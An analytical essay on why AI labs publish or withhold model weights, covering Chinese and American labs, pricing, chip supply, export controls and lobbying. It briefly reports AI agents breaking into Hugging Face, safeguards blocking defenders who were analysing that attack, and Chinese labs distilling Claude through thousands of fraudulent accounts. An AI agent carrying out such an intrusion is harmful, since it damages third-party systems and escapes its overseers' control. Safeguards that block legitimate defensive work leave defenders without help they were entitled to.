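Meta was once the most important open developer. In 2024 the open ecosystem relied mostly on Llama 3, according to *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert, 2025). Meta designed Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt lab, for its own products and did not release the weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter essay from Consensus Drift, discusses this change alongside a finding that a model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". It warns that many governments building national models will need a new base if Meta stays closed.

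Anthropic has never published a model's weights, and in April 2026 it gave only a select group of American organisations access to Claude Mythos. The model was skilled at hacking, and there were warnings that it could make bioweapons easier to build. In early June the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, called it novel for the department to treat giving someone access to a model as an export. The department authorised release to named trusted partners, and had lifted the controls by 9 July, when FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) came out. Anthropic made the original decision itself, but for some weeks in June it could not have opened access to everyone. It also sold the public Claude Fable 5, a counterpart to Mythos with added safeguards.

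### Why Chinese labs publish

Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, count cheap training through distillation among the causes, since a model that cost less to make costs less to give away. Most other explanations concern what a lab gets in return:

- Some developers believe in it. Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, told a conference in November 2026 that the company's opponent is "the passing time", not other developers. In the account in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026), Gao said nobody will care which firm develops AGI once it arrives.
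- Openness attracts researchers and investors. Webster says the attention that DeepSeek won showed other startups how well this could work, and Liang has given staff pride as one of his reasons.
- It builds trust abroad. Li Zixuan, a Zhipu director, said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when a Chinese company sells it, so Zhipu had to be open to enter that market at all.
- It saves chips. A lab that cannot get enough of them struggles to serve customers and train its next model at the same time, and a published model runs on other people's machines.
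- It hurts American labs, which find it harder to charge high prices when a nearly comparable model is free.

ByteDance and Alibaba are the best evidence that commercial position matters more than nationality in what a lab withholds. They face the same government and export controls as DeepSeek but have withheld more. They also own far more computing hardware, and each has a popular app or a large cloud business to sell a closed model through. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), lab leaders at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 called Alibaba's closed models a business decision. MiniMax shows the same pattern within one company. Through 2025 it published its text models and sold its video models as a service, and Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese customers pay little for text models but do pay for video generation.

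American challengers also publish their work. Reflection, a startup, released the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. Nvidia publishes most of the training data for its Nemotron models, which no lab in the table does for its flagships. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models themselves, so it would probably publish the data even if nobody there cared about openness.

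Moonshot's timing complicates the chip explanation. Demand for a new model is usually highest in its first days, so a lab that published mainly to relieve its own servers would upload the weights at launch. Moonshot instead served the model alone during those days. Its revenue-sharing terms fit the explanation better, because they let Moonshot earn money from other companies' chips. The same terms count against the idea that Moonshot is trying to ruin American labs, since the fee makes its model more expensive wherever another company hosts it.

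K3 is also a partial test of whether a Chinese lab stays open when it leads. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that K3 was the first Chinese model to top a leaderboard for frontend coding (building the part of a website that users see), displacing Claude Fable 5, and that Moonshot still published it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro then beat GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Yang Zhilin's 2024 reasoning implies that Moonshot should close its models once it leads, so either he has changed his mind or he does not think these results amount to leading. The second is quite possible, since neither result made Moonshot's model the best in the world overall.

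DeepInfer, the software DeepSeek uses to run its models for customers, is the strongest evidence of conviction among the releases. DeepSeek published it on 20 October 2026. Brand and Lambert say that the top labs all have very efficient software for this and that DeepSeek was the first to share it. They report estimates that DeepSeek's gross margin with it was as high as 90%, which means charging ten times what it costs to serve a request. Liang reportedly told investors that nobody could undercut DeepSeek if it charged six times its costs. Much of that protection came from DeepSeek's ability to run its models more cheaply than anyone else, and it has now given its competitors the method.

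DeepSeek may have had self-interested reasons to release DeepInfer. The software makes DeepSeek's models cheaper to run everywhere, which spreads them further. It came out days after the US government restricted federal civilian agencies from buying from DeepSeek, and a company losing direct access to American customers gives up less by helping American hosts serve them. But DeepSeek also publishes its training methods, which American labs with far more computing power can use. A company that mainly wanted to hurt those labs would keep such methods secret. Recruitment does not fully explain the release either, since share options were reportedly already keeping DeepSeek's staff in place. DeepSeek's record is therefore the hardest to explain without some sincere belief in openness, and Alibaba's is the easiest.

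### Why Western labs withhold

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and methods out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of such models. Since then, people have mostly argued about which reason counts for more.

Revenue is an obvious motive for withholding weights. Google and OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter in defence of open weights, which Anthropic refused to sign, but Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that both companies depend on selling access to closed models as much as Anthropic does.

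In a statement that Anthropic published that month, Amodei based his safety argument on how hard it is to monitor or withdraw open weights. The letter's signatories accept much of this. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia's copy of the letter, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Amodei and the signatories disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

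Webster notes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed. Fear of copying explains this better than safety or revenue does. Publishing a 2023 model makes the world no more dangerous when anyone can download K3.1 Pro, and hardly anyone would pay for a 2023 model today. But the weights would reveal how a lab designs its models, and the lab may still use some of those designs. Publishers and authors who are suing over training data might also find the weights useful. OpenAI trained new models for gpt-oss and left the original GPT-4 unpublished, which fits both worries. Publishing old models is feasible, as Elon Musk's xAI showed when it released a 2024 Grok model in August 2025 while selling Grok 4.

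Amodei wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "are a public good". Anthropic could contribute by releasing the weights of any of its early Claude models, but it has not done so or explained why.

Safety concerns explain the restriction on Mythos much better than fear of distillation does. Fear of distillation alone would also have been a reason to withhold the model, because nobody can train on the outputs of a model they cannot query. But Anthropic then sold Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards, even though the sale exposed it to distillation, as a company would if it worried mainly about misuse.

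Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform where most labs publish their model weights. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, which meant submitting real attack code. The safeguards blocked these requests because the labs could not tell whether they were helping an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

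Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark even though it was not leading, which does not fit well with the idea that labs release weights when they are behind and withhold them when they lead. Meta's own apps have billions of users, so it can earn money from a model without anyone else hosting it. ByteDance is in much the same position.

### Why Beijing has allowed it

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights whenever it wanted. Webster infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and asks why they didn't.

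Webster doubts that dissidents with open models will eventually frighten the Communist Party into a ban, as outsiders often expect. People in China must pass several identity checks to get online, the labs build some political discipline into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Anyone who tried to use one to organise a revolt would still have to reach the public through platforms the state watches.

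Hacking is a likelier trigger. British and American government testers rated recent Chinese models well behind the frontier in offensive hacking ability, which may have reassured Beijing. Webster adds that a better model would matter only to an attacker who wanted to harm China, had the skill and computing power to use it, and could not already do the damage with existing tools. He can imagine China's leaders being alarmed by a laboratory demonstration that AI helps to design a pathogen, but they might respond by requiring developers to remove dangerous training data.

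Officials also see benefits. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights let government bodies, banks and the armed forces run models offline on classified data. Open weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to a known model. Beijing hopes for influence too. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, writes that countries that adopt the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" attached to them.

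Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond DeepSeek* that this support has played a substantial role but is not guaranteed to continue. After Xi's July 2026 speech, The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicted a mix of open and closed models. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that as open models become nearly as risky as Mythos, China may decide they are "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

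By July 2026 the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release. Lab leaders in Shanghai that month nonetheless said they were under no pressure to stop releasing their models' weights openly. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the labs may not have heard yet, that officials may have disagreed, or that the planned restriction may have been narrower than a general ban.

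The draft rules that the ministry published on 16 October best fit the last of these. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. But according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they exclude access through APIs and apps, promise simpler licences for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public. The tightest provisions cover items listed in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), such as tools that generate malicious code and models trained on the state's most sensitive data. Brand and Lambert thought foreign commentators had overreacted, though the rules would create a system of controls that Beijing could tighten later. The exemption for public technology also gives labs a reason to publish before the rules become final. Moonshot published K3.1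 Pro's weights during the consultation, which ran until 15 November.

Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing it by cutting hacking data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have been worried about misuse, or about a ministry that had just proposed to control hacking tools. Either way, the Chinese lab accepted a less capable product to keep publishing.

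Chinese scholars have proposed a permanent system along these lines. Under one three-tier plan from Chen Bing of Nankai University, developers would only have to register basic models with the government. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not publish models that bear on national security.

Two of Beijing's reasons for tolerating open weights apply only while China is behind. Webster reports that Chinese experts expect American labs, about six months ahead, to run into any extraordinary danger first, which gives officials time to block a release. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing changes little, because only the United States has the computing power to use such models at a threatening scale and it already has better ones. If a Chinese lab took a clear lead and then stopped publishing, it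 might be following Beijing's orders, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its founder had ever meant to stay open.

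## Prices, spending and chips

A lab gives up little by publishing a model's weights once it has trained the model. It gives up revenue every day if it sells access cheaply, and computing power if it buys weaker chips to support a domestic supplier. DeepSeek is the best lab to examine for such sacrifices, because Liang reportedly told investors in May 2026 how the company sets its prices.

### DeepSeek's ten-month rule

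In the leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, Liang says the company charges enough for its API to earn back the price of a server in ten months. At that rate, a server would bring in 3.6 times its price over three years and 6 times over five, before electricity and staff costs. Liang's figure of a sixfold return therefore assumes a five-year life and steady earnings, which is optimistic in a business where prices fall quickly. If earnings halved every year, a server would bring in only about twice its price over five years.

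The rule does fit an older public figure. In February 2025 DeepSeek published an analysis of its R1 service, which ChinaTalk summarises as $562,027 of revenue a day at a profit margin of 545%. That margin is measured against costs, so revenue was about six and a half times costs. The revenue was theoretical, because DeepSeek assumed that every user paid R1's full price, although its chatbot was free. Linas, a finance newsletter, treats the match as a sign that the transcript is genuine, but a forger could also have used the 2025 figure.

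If doubling the price would nearly double revenue, as Liang claimed, and "nearly" means 1.9 times, customers would cut their use by only 5%. A company trying to maximize profit would raise its prices, because it would earn far more while serving slightly less demand. According to Gelonghui's copy, Liang thought sales could reach a few hundred million dollars a year, and that about a billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. Doubling the price might have taken sales a good part of the way to that billion.

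But the same claim implies that low prices are a poor tool for diffusion, because customers who hardly react to a higher price should hardly react to a lower one either. Liang accepted this. When someone in the meeting commented that a ten-month payback was too profitable, he agreed that there was room to cut prices but said further cuts would add little use because everybody could already afford the service. If he is right, DeepSeek's restraint on prices mostly benefits people who would have used the model anyway.

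Liang may have underestimated how much price matters. He told the same investors that DeepSeek had first set one model's price high because it feared too much demand, which makes sense only if a high price puts people off. Developers may also ignore a price rise for a week and then choose a different model for their next product. In that case, doubling the price would gain DeepSeek less than Liang said, and he is giving up less than he thinks by not doing it.

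There is also a selfish reason to stop at ten months. Economists use the term *limit pricing* for setting a price so low that newcomers cannot make money. Liang is confident that nobody can undercut DeepSeek because he estimates that even Alibaba or Tencent would pay several times as much to run the same model. At twice DeepSeek's price, some hosts could make money, and they would be free to offer the model because its weights are public. A greedy company with open weights might therefore charge much the same price as a restrained one. Liang expected the sixfold return to shrink to four or three times in the future, and competition would reduce it in the same way regardless of his intentions.

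The pricing rule is decent evidence that DeepSeek does not overcharge its customers in the short run, but it can't show whether goodwill or the threat of competition from other hosts keeps the price down. The release of DeepInfer is better evidence on that point.

### What other labs charge

Labs charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, with one price for text that goes into the model and another for text that comes out. These were list prices in dollars per million tokens at the beginning of December 2025:

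| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Zhipu GLM-4.6 | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | 1.25 | 10.00 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Each of the four Chinese models was cheaper than any of the three American ones. Anthropic charged about 60 times as much as DeepSeek for output. Much of that gap must come from costs, since it is hard to believe Anthropic was earning hundreds of times what a reply cost to produce. The American models were also better, so the lower Chinese prices would not attract customers who needed the better models.

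Among Chinese labs, Moonshot charged about six times as much as DeepSeek for output and Zhipu about five times as much, so DeepSeek's low price is partly its own policy and not just typical of Chinese labs. In February 2026, Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% when demand exceeded its capacity, as an ordinary business would.

DeepSeek instead lowered its price for input that its servers had recently processed. The price fell from $0.028 per million tokens for V3.2, which had no off-peak discount, to $0.003 off-peak for V4.1-Flash, launched in September 2026. An off-peak discount also puts otherwise idle chips to use, so a company could offer one for commercial reasons alone. But if DeepSeek still follows the ten-month rule, it passes each software improvement on to customers as a lower price, whereas a lab that priced by what customers would pay could keep the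 saving.

### Where the money comes from

DeepSeek can afford this partly because its founder is rich. Its first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to a Chinese account translated by the newsletter Sinocism (2026). Liang, the founder, put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The state's AI investment fund put in 1 billion, about 2% of the round. The round valued the company at 367.5 billion yuan ($54.3 billion) before the new money. Linas, citing a regulatory filing, gives about $52 billion *after* the new money, and the two figures cannot both be right.

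Zhipu and MiniMax had to ask the public. In their Hong Kong listings, a day apart in January 2026, Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million, together less than a sixth of DeepSeek's round. Their prospectuses show why they needed it:

- Zhipu had revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 2.4 billion. It spent about eight times its revenue on research and development.
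- MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and lost $512 million. Much of that loss came from revaluing its investors' shares, and without such items it lost about $186 million.

MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day and Zhipu's rose 13%, despite the companies' losses. Both now have shareholders who will want the losses to end, and neither has a founder able to put in 20 billion yuan. If low prices depend on a patient owner, DeepSeek is more likely than the other two to keep its prices low for now. In The Low Down's translation, Liang's fallback for public investors is to go "all-in on selling APIs" if technical progress stops.

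In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, an average of about $18 billion a year. That November Wu said the figure might turn out to be too small. Amazon, which rents computing power to Anthropic, said in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year. Alphabet, Google's parent, expected to invest $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. DeepSeek's whole funding round would pay for about two weeks of Amazon's plan. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Its revenue was then running at about $20 billion a year.

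JPMorganChase reads such differences as "different theories of how AI competition is won", which is the two-camp picture again, with budgets as the evidence.

Lower Chinese spending is weak evidence that Chinese labs consider frontier computing power the wrong bet. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI datacentres as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend less because they cannot get the chips to fill more datacentres. Liang's remarks also point to a shortage of chips rather than doubts about their value. He told investors that he would love to spend the entire 50 billion yuan on chips within six months, since money in the bank earned about 2% while a server paid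 for itself in ten months. But chips were so scarce that he thought DeepSeek would do superbly to spend even 20 billion in 2026.

The chip shortage also affects how much low prices slow DeepSeek's research. If the company already had more money than it could spend on chips, doubling its prices would have bought it few additional chips, at least in 2026, so Liang could be generous to customers without slowing his research much. If chips become easy to buy, each price cut would mean fewer of them for research, and his two aims would conflict.

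### The chips DeepSeek buys

In May 2026 DeepSeek reportedly had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, the generation before its newest. Most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang expected large deliveries over the following months, "basically all Nvidia". Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, while the big internet companies were getting more than 100,000. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips, presumably Nvidia chips that export controls forbid.

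Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. DeepSeek's allotment of 16,000 would then equal around 8,000 H100s, well below what it already had from Nvidia. The allotment is only about 1% of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Liang told investors that it would be enough to train a model of the current generation but not the next.

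DeepSeek's help for Huawei is mostly software. Programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA tools for so long that switching to another chip means rewriting a lot of code. DeepSeek's answer is TileLang, a programming language that lets people write that code quickly and then adapt it to different chips. Liang said DeepSeek had already trained V3 on Nvidia hardware without relying on Nvidia's software, losing 1% or 2% in efficiency. He predicted that within a year everyone would see that software was no longer a reason to avoid Chinese chips, and that the remaining problem would be making enough of them.

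According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured how V4 ran on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD systems from the day it came out, and reported a hundredfold performance improvement within 26 days. Software has a lot of room to improve. Zhipu, which US rules bar from buying Nvidia's chips, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware.

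Using only Huawei chips would also make the ten-month rule harder for DeepSeek to meet. Liang equated four of Huawei's Ascend 950s with one of Nvidia's GB300s, and said he would accept paying twice as much for the same work. He expected Nvidia's chips to last five years and Huawei's three at most, because old Huawei chips would use too much electricity to be worth running. At twice the cost and DeepSeek's current prices, Huawei chips would pay for themselves in 20 months and return 1.8 times their cost over three years, compared with six times over five years for Nvidia's. That would leave little profit after power and staff. To run entirely on Huawei chips, DeepSeek would have to raise its prices, find large savings in its software or wait for Huawei's chips to get cheaper.

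DeepSeek's purchase of Huawei chips is some evidence that Liang wants independence, since he had better uses for the money. But the purchase was small, and it would please Beijing and protect DeepSeek against tighter American rules, so even a founder who cared only about DeepSeek might have made it.

Alibaba and ByteDance have also worked around the chip shortage by training their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian datacentres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. This was legal because American law controls the sale of chips but not their remote use. The practice makes Alibaba more dependent on American chips, despite what its executives say about self-reliance.

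### How far Huawei is behind

In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic put Huawei's total computing output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures match those McGuire published in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the power of each company's chips, taken from their published product plans, by the number of chips each might make. The 4% comes from McGuire's high case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, twice the number in the middle case. Anthropic wrote that Huawei "will" produce this share and did not mention that it was the high case. Using the high case favoured Huawei, so it made Anthropic's argument for a widening gap look slightly weaker.

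Other estimates are similar. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites one from the Institute for Progress that compares Huawei with all American production, not just Nvidia's.

| Estimate | Huawei's share in 2026 | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 4% of Nvidia | 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, middle case | Under 3% of Nvidia | 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | Under 4% of Nvidia | About 1% through 2028, using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory |
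| Institute for Progress | 1–2% of the United States | No figure |

Epoch AI's analysis explains the low share. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, each with roughly seven times the rated computing power. The worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI thinks about 240,000 will use Chinese-made stacks, about 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest, around a third, will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

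Chinese chip factories are expanding, but Epoch AI does not expect them to close the gap this decade. Even under very optimistic assumptions about memory, it puts Huawei's output in 2030 at only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. Liang was more hopeful, expecting shortages for about three years but doubting that China would still be stuck in five. Forkast reports a Bernstein forecast that Chinese chips will meet 55% of Chinese demand by 2027, and that by 2028 the country will be able to make more than it needs. The Epoch AI and Bernstein forecasts can both hold if demand in China stays far below demand in America, because China could then meet its own demand and still have much less computing power.

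The 4% also overstates the shortage that Chinese labs face, because Huawei is not their only supplier. They have chips from other Chinese makers, Nvidia chips bought before the rules tightened, smuggled chips and rented ones. Another study, cited in Anthropic's paper, estimates America's advantage over China's whole AI sector at about 11 to 1, and only if Washington tightens its rules. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same arithmetic power as an H100 and more memory. A Reuters headline on the Council on Foreign Relations website reports a House committee's finding that Washington approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for China in six months. If those were all H200s and Nvidia delivered them, they would roughly equal Huawei's entire output for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s.

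### How much a chip lead decides

Anthropic's case for a lead depends on chips mattering most. Its May paper states that most gains in AI capability have historically come from using more compute, and that better algorithms are "not a substitute for it". On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, placed more emphasis on algorithms, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used.

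By that measure DeepSeek has enough chips for a single training run. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. At 30% of that speed, a reasonable guess for a large training run, 20,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 14 weeks. Liang told investors that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as America's biggest, because it would take 50,000 GB300s. He may be right about the very largest models, but he was estimating from outside, as most people do, and judging by Kaplan's figures, a lab can probably reach the frontier with fewer chips.

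Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two Anthropic statements therefore mostly agree, since the experiments that produce algorithms need compute. But they have different implications for a follower, which can pick up algorithms that leak from a rival but cannot copy its datacentre. If algorithms now drive most progress, the length of a lead depends heavily on how long the leader can keep its methods secret, and a ban on chip sales does not stop methods from leaking.

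Surprisingly, Liang sounded more like Anthropic's policy paper than like Kaplan. While asking investors to pay for chips, he told them that every gap with the United States, in talent, models and applications, was due to computing power, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less.

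## Who may use the models, and what labs ask of governments

Export controls keep chips from a rival, but the rival can still learn from any model it can query. A lab that wants to protect a lead therefore also has to limit who can use its models. Turning customers away costs money, so access rules are fairly good evidence of what a lab believes. Lobbying is weaker evidence, because a lab gives up little by asking for a rule unless the rule would also bind it.

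### Anthropic's Chinese customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company that is more than half Chinese-owned, wherever it operates. Anthropic already refused customers inside China, but a Chinese group could get around that through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Anthropic said Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to help their own AI catch up.

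An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and that competitors would gain some of the business. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a $200 million loss would have been about 4% of it. That is a real but small loss for a company whose annualized revenue had risen by about $4 billion in eight months. The rule also made Claude harder to copy, which a company would want even if it had no interest in geopolitics.

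Anthropic has been less strict about investors. In a July 2025 memo to staff that *Wired* published, Amodei wrote that the company would seek money from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the funding round that Anthropic announced the same week as its new rule on Chinese owners.

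### The distillation accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the labs mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using tools, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. The three companies did not immediately reply to reporters.

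OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025. It repeated the complaint in a February 2026 memo to a House committee, saying that people linked to DeepSeek had used other companies' servers to disguise their access to its models. DeepSeek answered the first accusation in material that *Nature* published with the R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers said they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that their base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text that OpenAI's models had written.

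The 16 million exchanges amount to less than they sound. If each produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, worth $800,000 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's share was under 1%, which can hardly explain how it kept up. MiniMax's share could have helped it a great deal, since a lab can teach a model a specific skill with far less text than it needs for basic training. Anthropic could count only the accounts it caught, so the true total may be higher.

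In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic cited a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs used distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. Anthropic added that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so chip controls would also hinder distillation. It asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law does not clearly forbid them. Critics of the American labs object to this complaint because those labs trained on other people's writing without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

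### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has also refused a demand from its own government, at greater risk. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said that today's models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and offered to help with research to improve their reliability.

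On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said it had accepted the wording about lawful purposes while keeping similar limits. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI amended it. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

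Anthropic's refusal to sign is among the best evidence in its record that it cares about more than revenue or influence. It made up for some of what it lost, since the Claude app went to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend. The limits were also narrow. By June Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. That fits what Amodei has written about national defence.

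The dispute also shows a problem that Anthropic's policy papers leave out of their case for a lead. A company can help its country get ahead without having much say over what the country then does. DeepSeek has even less say, at least over how its published models are used. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and DeepSeek cannot take back weights it has published.

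### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed sorting countries into three tiers. Countries that committed to "democratic AI" would be in the first tier and could buy American systems freely, while China would be in the last. OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and wanted first-tier countries to ban Chinese models that threatened users' privacy or security. It also asked for freedom to train on copyrighted material and relief from state AI laws, in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. Every item would have helped OpenAI, so we can't tell from the submission whether its concern for democracy was sincere.

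Two months later the company launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build datacentres and to offer local versions of ChatGPT. It described the programme as a way to spread AI on democratic rails. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies without competitive national elections, where OpenAI and several other companies planned a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Amodei ranks undemocratic countries that host large datacentres third on his list of actors who might seize power with AI. OpenAI could reply that the Emirates would otherwise have bought from China, but that is an argument for spreading American technology whether or not the buyer is a democracy.

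OpenAI has since used the word "democratic" differently. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a blueprint for regulating American labs that the company published on 2 June 2026. The blueprint included a "reverse federalism" that would write some recent and pending state laws into federal law. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state regulation of AI, in line with OpenAI's earlier position. The money was their own, but few outsiders would find OpenAI's blueprint more convincing evidence of the company's position than a donation of that size. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation.

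### Zhipu's offer and the limits Chinese labs set

In a June 2025 account of Zhipu, OpenAI described a company doing for Beijing roughly what OpenAI for Countries does for Washington. It said Zhipu had offices in the Middle East, Britain, Singapore and Malaysia, more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment, and leaders who often met Communist Party officials. Zhipu said that year it had formed an alliance with partners in Southeast Asia and in countries along China's Belt and Road trade network to build national models, and presented this as help for countries that wanted their own.

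Zhipu has some undisputed government ties. In March 2025 it took money from investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. But a Chinese startup that needs capital has few large investors to choose from, and Zhipu had just lost access to American technology. For buyers, the important difference between Zhipu's offer and OpenAI's is that only Zhipu lets customers keep the model's weights.

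Chinese labs mostly sell to anyone who will buy, including Americans, and the restrictions they set themselves are modest. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. DeepSeek came closer to the American practice in February 2026, when Reuters reported that it had not let Nvidia and AMD tune their chips to its next model before launch, as developers usually do, and had given Huawei a head start of several weeks. This was an odd choice for a company that spoke of AI for everyone, though it delayed the American chipmakers only until the release. The Chinese government's draft export rules would allow far stricter limits than the labs' own.

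### The allies Washington cut off

Amodei's plan for a coalition assumes that its members will share the benefits of AI, but in June 2026 export controls briefly cut them off from Anthropic's newest models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026, Carnegie Endowment) recounts that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks earlier, and that all of them lost access. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were unavailable for twenty days. Washington also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly for a time.

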